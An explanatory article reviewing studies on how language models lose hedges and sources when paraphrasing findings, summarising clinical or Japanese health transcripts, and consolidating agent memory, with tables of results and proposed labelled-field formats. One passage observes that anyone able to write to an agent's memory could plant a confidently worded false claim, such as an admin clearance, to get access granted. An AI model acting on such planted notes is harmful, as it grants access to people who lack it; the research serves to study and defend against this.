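Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, a rewrite distorts it whenever

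c(rewrite) − c(source) ≠ 0

The researchers estimated c by having GPT-5.4-mini compare each pair of texts twice, once in each order, with neither labelled as the original. If the two verdicts were opposite, the pair counted as a tie. People often disagree about such comparisons, and agreement among 129 annotators was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini matched their average judgement better than a typical annotator did.

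The table covers three of the larger models in the study. The science task was to rewrite a finding as if for *The New York Times*, and the radiology task was to paraphrase a sentence.

| Model | Science: certainty raised | Science: certainty lowered | Radiology: certainty raised | Radiology: certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
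| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

All three models raised certainty more often than they lowered it when they paraphrased radiology reports. GPT-5.4 did the opposite in the science task, so newer models don't always make claims firmer. The newspaper style may have caused some of the changes, since journalists also drop hedges. But when journalists reported the same findings, they changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases, although they had different information and goals.

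Models were more likely to raise the certainty of hedged sentences than of others. In the study's main comparison of five mostly smaller models, four raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain scientific findings. The models did so for 25–30% of uncertain radiology sentences. Neither set of texts contains many tentative plans, such as "We could aim for Friday."

Differences in length did not fully account for the results, and a paraphrase can be as long as its source. A model can therefore drop a hedge when it rewrites a message, even if there is room for the original wording. The models also raised certainty more often than they lowered it when working on whole research abstracts, including when summarising them, though the researchers haven't checked those results against human judgements.

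In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) examined phrases such as "possible pneumonia" in 1,200 clinical documents. They asked gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarise each document for another clinician. The summaries kept only 50–55% of the conditions the researchers had marked. Of those they kept, 38–42% lost their qualifying word or phrase and appeared as definite statements, while about 2% became more tentative.

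These percentages include denials as well as hedges; 35% of the marked phrases were denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia". A program found the phrases using fixed rules, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. If a model reworded a hedge in a way the rules didn't cover, the program could have counted it as lost.

Failure to recognise uncertainty doesn't fully explain the models' errors. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash put 78.4% of phrases into the right one of five levels of certainty. In its summaries, it kept the original level for only 45.6% of the conditions it mentioned. The two tests used different samples, but the gap suggests that a model can recognise a hedge and still leave it out. Similarly, *Reading with Intent* found that telling models which passages were sarcastic barely improved their answers.

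Telling the model to preserve uncertainty worked better than the general request for accuracy that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. In the clinical summaries, this kind of instruction, combined with a ban on adding interpretations, reduced the share of definite statements from 38–42% to 24–29%. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their science prompts, including one not to change the certainty. The share of rewrites that changed it fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common.

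The advice on temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's word choices vary, is less consistent. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of zero because it cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero increased distortion by 9–20% compared with 1, mostly by making texts sound more certain. The two studies used different models and measured different errors, so both results may be right, but a low temperature isn't a dependable way to protect hedges.

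### Conversational hedges in Japanese transcripts

Meetings contain more casual hedges than scientific papers. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) studied transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. One of the researchers had labelled 64 of the videos misleading and 10 reliable. The same language model judged each video from its title, its description and one of four versions of the transcript. The researchers also compared how often, per word, the transcripts used conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", and formal ones, such as "it is considered that" and "not necessarily".

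| Version of the transcript | Accuracy | Misleading videos judged reliable | Conversational hedges | Formal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.5% | 1 of 64 | – | – |
| Summary by a small model, Qwen2 7B | 54.1% | 32 of 64 | Fell | Rose |
| Passages chosen by a search program | 77.0% | 14 of 64 | Fell | No significant change |
| Health-related sentences, copied word for word | 82.4% | 9 of 64 | No significant change | No significant change |

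Summaries mainly removed conversational hedges, such as the "maybe" in "Maybe we could aim for Friday." Formal hedges increased, but by less than the conversational ones fell. Words that express certainty also became less common, so the summaries did not simply sound more certain.

A summary can have a lower rate of hedges without making any particular claim firmer, because it may have left out the whole claim or removed a "kind of" that was only filler. The study also doesn't establish that losing hedges caused the wrong verdicts, since the summaries lost emotional and social language too. The accuracy figures should be read with some caution, because calling every video misleading would have been right 86.5% of the time. With the full text, the model wrongly called six of the ten reliable videos misleading.

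Copying sentences preserved the hedges best, but it keeps a hedge only if the program that chooses which sentences to copy selects the one containing it. In a sample of eight videos, the program found only 22.7% of the health-related sentences that a researcher had marked.

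## Hedged remarks that an agent's memory stores as facts

When an agent's long-term memory loses a hedge, the agent may rely on the altered note in later sessions without seeing the original conversation again, whereas someone reading a meeting summary can usually still check the transcript. The most direct evidence on hedges lost from agent memory comes from four preprints. Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote three of them alone, and two researchers at New York University wrote the fourth.

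### From a remark to an action

*Mem0* (2025) describes a system that consolidates memory in two phases. In the extraction phase, a language model picks out facts to keep from the messages. In the update phase, the system compares each new fact with similar ones already in memory and decides, for instance, whether to add it or replace an old one.

Suppose the manager writes "Maybe we could aim for Friday for the draft?" on Wednesday 7 October 2026. In an invented but typical sequence, her remark could go through these steps:

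1. The model extracts the draft and the date as worth remembering.
2. It rewrites them as a sentence that makes sense by itself: "The draft is due on 9 October 2026."
3. The software stores the sentence with an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning.
4. The next day, in a new session, the manager asks the agent to update her team on current work. The software retrieves the notes whose embeddings are closest to her request and adds them to the prompt.
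5. The agent tells the team that the draft is due tomorrow.

The error arises in the second step. A stored note has to make sense without the conversation, so the model replaces "Friday" with a date. This is useful, but it also makes a loose suggestion look precise. The instructions may also encourage statements without hedges. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) reproduces a consolidation prompt, inspired by Mem0, under which each memory must be "one concise English declarative sentence" without any record of where it came from. Such a sentence could include a "maybe", but the prompt contains no instruction to keep one.

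Retrieval doesn't favour the hedged version either. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, compared embeddings by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Compared with "Alice's clearance is admin", a version with "probably" scored 0.91 and an equally confident paraphrase scored 0.90. If a memory store contained both hedged and unhedged versions of a claim, a search would find them about equally easily.

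### A promotion that nobody corrected

The main experiments in *Manufactured Confidence* use an agent that decides who may open company resources. The four clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. The agent can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it to someone else if it can't determine the person's clearance.

One test covers the ordinary case, with no attacker. Early in a long conversation, someone mentions that Alice has become an admin, and the conversation moves on. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, each processed four such conversations. In one version, someone later says that Alice is only a viewer again. Both products updated their notes, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. In the other version, Alice loses the role in a session that the memory system never sees. Both products still listed her as an admin, and the agent wrongly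 granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

The stored notes read like official records. In a related test, a message about a broken coffee machine also included the remark "Alice made admin last Friday". mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." LangMem stored that it had happened "last week", which becomes misleading as the note gets older.

Rewriting may not have caused all the wrongful grants. No memory system could record a change that nobody reported to it, and an exact copy of the remark would also have been out of date. The test did not include an exact copy for comparison. mem0's note also includes an approximate date that a careful agent could use, although Kwon argues that the stored fact shows no sign of its age.

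A separate comparison did include a store that keeps every message word for word. Kwon gave each system the news about Alice in five wordings. mem0 and LangMem turned all five into statements of fact and left out who had made the claim. But none of the five messages contains a hedge. "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" is casual, yet its writer presents it as true. The comparison therefore shows that the products drop the source and the casual tone, but it doesn't show that they drop hedges. When given the exact wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped granting the requests, while the other four models that made the decisions granted them as often as before.

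A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did use hedges. Zep stores facts in a graph and tracks how they change. In a test with 12 invented people, it never stored "probably an admin" as a flat fact, but it stored "rumor has it" claims as flat facts in 11 cases. Zep kept the original message alongside the new fact, so an agent could in principle check it.

### Confident wording and named sources

To find out what the agents were responding to, Kwon left out the memory system and put different versions of the note directly into the prompt. Every version falsely described Alice as an admin. The table shows the share of decisions in which each model wrongly granted access. The last row comes from another test with the same design.

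| Wording of the note | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Cites the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
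| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |

Any agent that accepted the note as true would score 81% because of the mix of requests, so the five identical figures don't separately measure how gullible each model is.

Most hedges sharply reduced wrongful grants, but naming an ordinary user as the source made a clear difference only for Haiku. The agents mostly responded to how certain the note sounded, regardless of the source given. Anyone who can write to an agent's memory could exploit this by stating a false claim confidently.

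The hedge "reportedly" had little effect, and the models' written explanations suggest two different reasons. GPT-4o-mini and Llama ignored the word in all 19 of their grants that Kwon examined. Sonnet mentioned that the evidence was weak in 18 of 19 but granted access anyway. These counts are rough because they come from a keyword search, but they suggest that an agent can notice a hedge without giving it enough weight.

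Kwon repeated the main test with an agent that approves expenses. Naming a source again made no difference, but hedges were less effective than in the main test. When the note said the budget was "probably around" some amount, Sonnet wrongly approved 33% of expenses, compared with 38% when the note gave the amount without a hedge. "Probably" may have less effect before an amount of money because people often use it there to mean that the figure is approximately right.

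Kwon changed the extraction prompt to tell the model to keep any hedge, attribution or sign that a claim was unverified. Wrongful grants based on hedged hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that had been confident from the start. When given a staff directory as a second source, three models made no wrongful grants, although the directory was always right by design. A general instruction to distrust the memory was much less useful, because the agents then escalated every request, including those where the memory was correct.

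### Hearsay and business email

The introduction to Kwon's later paper on memory formats cites an earlier study in which 55% of memory notes from conversational hearsay lost the information that lets a reader judge a claim, such as who said it, how sure they were and when it was true. The figure for notes from business email was 7%.

The earlier study, *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), is narrower because its percentages cover only notes that the labeller had already judged bad. Of 20 bad notes from hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on the claim's scope, compared with two of 29 bad notes from email. In a hypothetical set of 100 notes, if 20 were bad and 11 of those had lost one of these details, the fault would affect 11% of all notes, not 55%.

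The hearsay conversations were also artificial, written by Kwon to contain hearsay. Kwon was the only labeller and gave the same label 70% of the time when judging 40 of the email notes again. The difference between the two groups is too large to be explained by chance, but Kwon also selected and labelled them in different ways. The safest conclusion is that lost standing is a more common kind of error where people pass on rumours than in ordinary business email.

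Most of the bad email notes instead contained claims that were wrong, invented or merely inferred. One note said "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but the email had only asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report. A list of hedges would not catch this error, because the model had turned a question into a fact about two people's jobs.

Kwon also tested mem0 on ten messages that contained hedged hearsay. mem0 wrote eight notes, and a program that looks for lost hedges and sources flagged five of them. One message began "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access". mem0 stored that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which dropped the hedge and added a date that nobody had mentioned. This is better evidence of lost hedges than the five messages in *Manufactured Confidence*, because this message did contain a hedge. However, Kwon ran the test only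 once, and the program also wrongly flagged one of five notes from confident messages.

When asked to check 44 real notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 30% of those that the labeller considered misleading, and Claude Sonnet 5 found 50%. The program found 95%, though Kwon had tuned its settings on those notes. The models often passed a note because it preserved the "core fact", but a note that drops only the hedge still preserves that fact. On unusual phrasings that Kwon wrote to defeat the program, Haiku found 92% and the program found 58%.

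### A separate field for certainty

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, proposes writing a claim's standing into labelled fields. For the manager's remark, the note might look like this:

| Field | What it records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | What someone asserted | The draft will be ready on Friday 9 October |
| SOURCE | Who or what it came from | The manager, in the team chat |
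| CERTAINTY | Asserted, hedged, rumor or unverified | Hedged |
| AS_OF | When the claim held | 7 October 2026 |

The test compared labelled notes with notes that gave the same information in brackets after the claim, such as "(per the patient's son; not confirmed)". The labelled notes here had fields for source and certainty but not date. Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects from medicine to scheduling. A model compressed each note together with seven irrelevant ones, into at most 25 words in one condition and 12 in the other. A model that saw only the compressed text then judged whether the text presented the claim as established, presented it as uncertain or otherwise qualified, or left it out.

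| Model and claims | Standing kept with labels | Standing kept with brackets | Claims favouring labels / brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, first 60 claims | 30.3% | 14.4% | 37 / 2 |
| Sonnet 4.5, first 60 claims | 56.1% | 40.8% | 30 / 8 |
| Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% | 38 / 1 |

Labels raised retention by about 15 points on both models. Kwon published a prediction and a rule for judging it before testing the new claims, so the result can't come from choosing claims that worked. Even with labels, Haiku lost the claim's standing about 70% of the time. Sometimes it dropped the claim altogether, which leaves no false fact behind. The word limits were also severe, and Kwon reports only a small effect when there was more room.

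Some results did not fit Kwon's expectation that a compressor would keep labelled fields because they look like content and cut a bracketed aside because it looks like phrasing. Labels did help, by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet compared with the same lines without labels. But the test found no clear difference between the labelled fields and ordinary full sentences, such as "This came from the patient's son. It is unconfirmed". Replacing a terse phrase with full sentences added 12.5 points on Haiku and almost nothing on Sonnet. Lengthening the bracketed note with irrelevant words gave no reliable benefit. There may be no single reason why the fields work.

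Fields did worst when sources disagreed. For one claim, the sales team said the Helsinki office owned a customer relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin. A single source field has to fit both into one phrase. The consolidation prompt in *H-Mem* (2026) tells the model to record a conflict without choosing a side, and to merge events into a long-term memory only if at least two separate source events support it. The two-event requirement would keep a single stray remark out of the merged memory, but a rumour repeated by two people could still get in.

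The evidence is thin in places. Kwon wrote all the test claims, both models come from Anthropic, and Kwon alone checked a sample of the automatic judgements. The paper withdraws nine earlier findings, including a difference between model families that disappeared when the test grew from ten claims to 60.

No agent acted on the compressed notes, so the test doesn't show that labels lead to better decisions. In the access-control experiments, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen made as many wrongful grants as before when Kwon added a remark to the false record saying that nobody had verified it. An agent might ignore "CERTAINTY: hedged" in the same way. However, ordinary software can read a field, unlike a "maybe" inside a sentence. A calendar tool could refuse to enter any deadline marked as hedged until the manager confirms it, even if the model ignores the label. This would fail if the model had filled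 in the field wrongly.

### Timing and modality over repeated rewrites

Many memory systems rewrite their notes whenever new information arrives, and this can gradually distort the notes. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call this distortion "semantic drift" in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, but their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure it.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed machine-written memories from extraction through repeated consolidation. They counted changes to when an event is supposed to happen (temporal drift) and to whether it is planned, uncertain or real (modality drift).

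| Model writing the memories | Timing changed at extraction | Timing changed by round 4 | Modality changed at extraction | Modality changed by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Rates this high don't require any single rewrite to be terrible. If each rewrite distorts a fraction d of the memories that are still correct, and later rewrites never repair them, then the distorted share after n rewrites is

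1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 0.25, this gives 68% after four rewrites.

But the table doesn't show that rewriting caused the whole increase. Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive, because the set of memories, the settings of the model that wrote them and the range of messages they cited also changed between rounds. Later rounds may have contained memories that were harder to get right. The figures at extraction are easier to interpret because they come before any repeated rewriting. At that stage, the modality of 12–16% of memories had already changed.

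Liu and Zhao also examined 400 unedited notes drawn from two public collections of long conversations. They split each note into everything that has to be true for the whole note to hold. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence for the move, for the job and for the causal link between them. If O(m) is the set of these requirements for a memory m, and E is the evidence from earlier messages, then

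m is supported by E only if every o in O(m) is supported by E

Two model instances labelled the requirements independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample. Of the 391 notes with a clear verdict, 78 (20%) went beyond what the earlier conversation supported.

One stored note turned a future plan into a present activity. In the conversation, Sharon Brown aspires to establish a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her friends and contacts as generally supportive. The note has her already building the academy with their help, though the project may not exist yet. Another note describes a man as having already made body modifications to his car, when he had said he was learning about them. An agent that relied on either note might congratulate the person on something they had only talked about, or plan their schedule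 around it.

Newer designs are meant to keep plans separate from facts. *SLICE-Mem* (2026) has a separate category for future plans, commitments and deadlines, and tells the model not to store unsupported guesses or rumour-like chat. Under these rules, Sharon's academy should remain recorded as a plan. The manager's "Maybe we could aim for Friday" is harder to classify, because it is tentative but concerns a deadline. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) stores each pending intention with references to the messages that support it and leaves the wording of the goal unchanged. That should prevent drift from repeated rewriting, but it would also preserve any mistake in the first version.

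### Wrong memories and missing memories

A system could check each note against the conversation before storing it. When Liu and Zhao tested three models as checkers, the models accepted 59% to 90% of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and the method.

Besides letting false deadlines through, a checker can discard real ones when the checks are stricter. Liu and Zhao took valid notes and asked the checkers to confirm four additional details, all of which were true. The share of valid notes that Gemma accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's hardly changed.

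To compare the harm from these two errors, Liu and Zhao gave a model the same context each time and changed only one memory, which was correct, distorted or missing. They asked one question whose answer the distortion would change and another that only this memory could answer. They then calculated two effects:

harm from a distorted memory = P(wrong | distorted) − P(wrong | correct), on the first question

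harm from a missing memory = P(wrong | missing) − P(wrong | correct), on the second question

Distorted memories raised the failure rate by 84–93 percentage points across the three models, and missing memories raised it by 93–99.5 points. The effects are large partly because the questions depended entirely on the memory under test. The test used only 39 pairs of examples and measured answers to questions rather than actions.

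These figures don't mean that losing a memory is worse than distorting one, because the two effects come from different questions and involve different kinds of failure. Before counting any results, Liu and Zhao required each model to recognise a missing memory in at least 80% of control cases, so many of the failures with a missing memory were probably admissions that nothing was on record. An agent that finds no deadline for the draft can ask the manager when she needs it, but it will probably just use a false deadline if it finds one.
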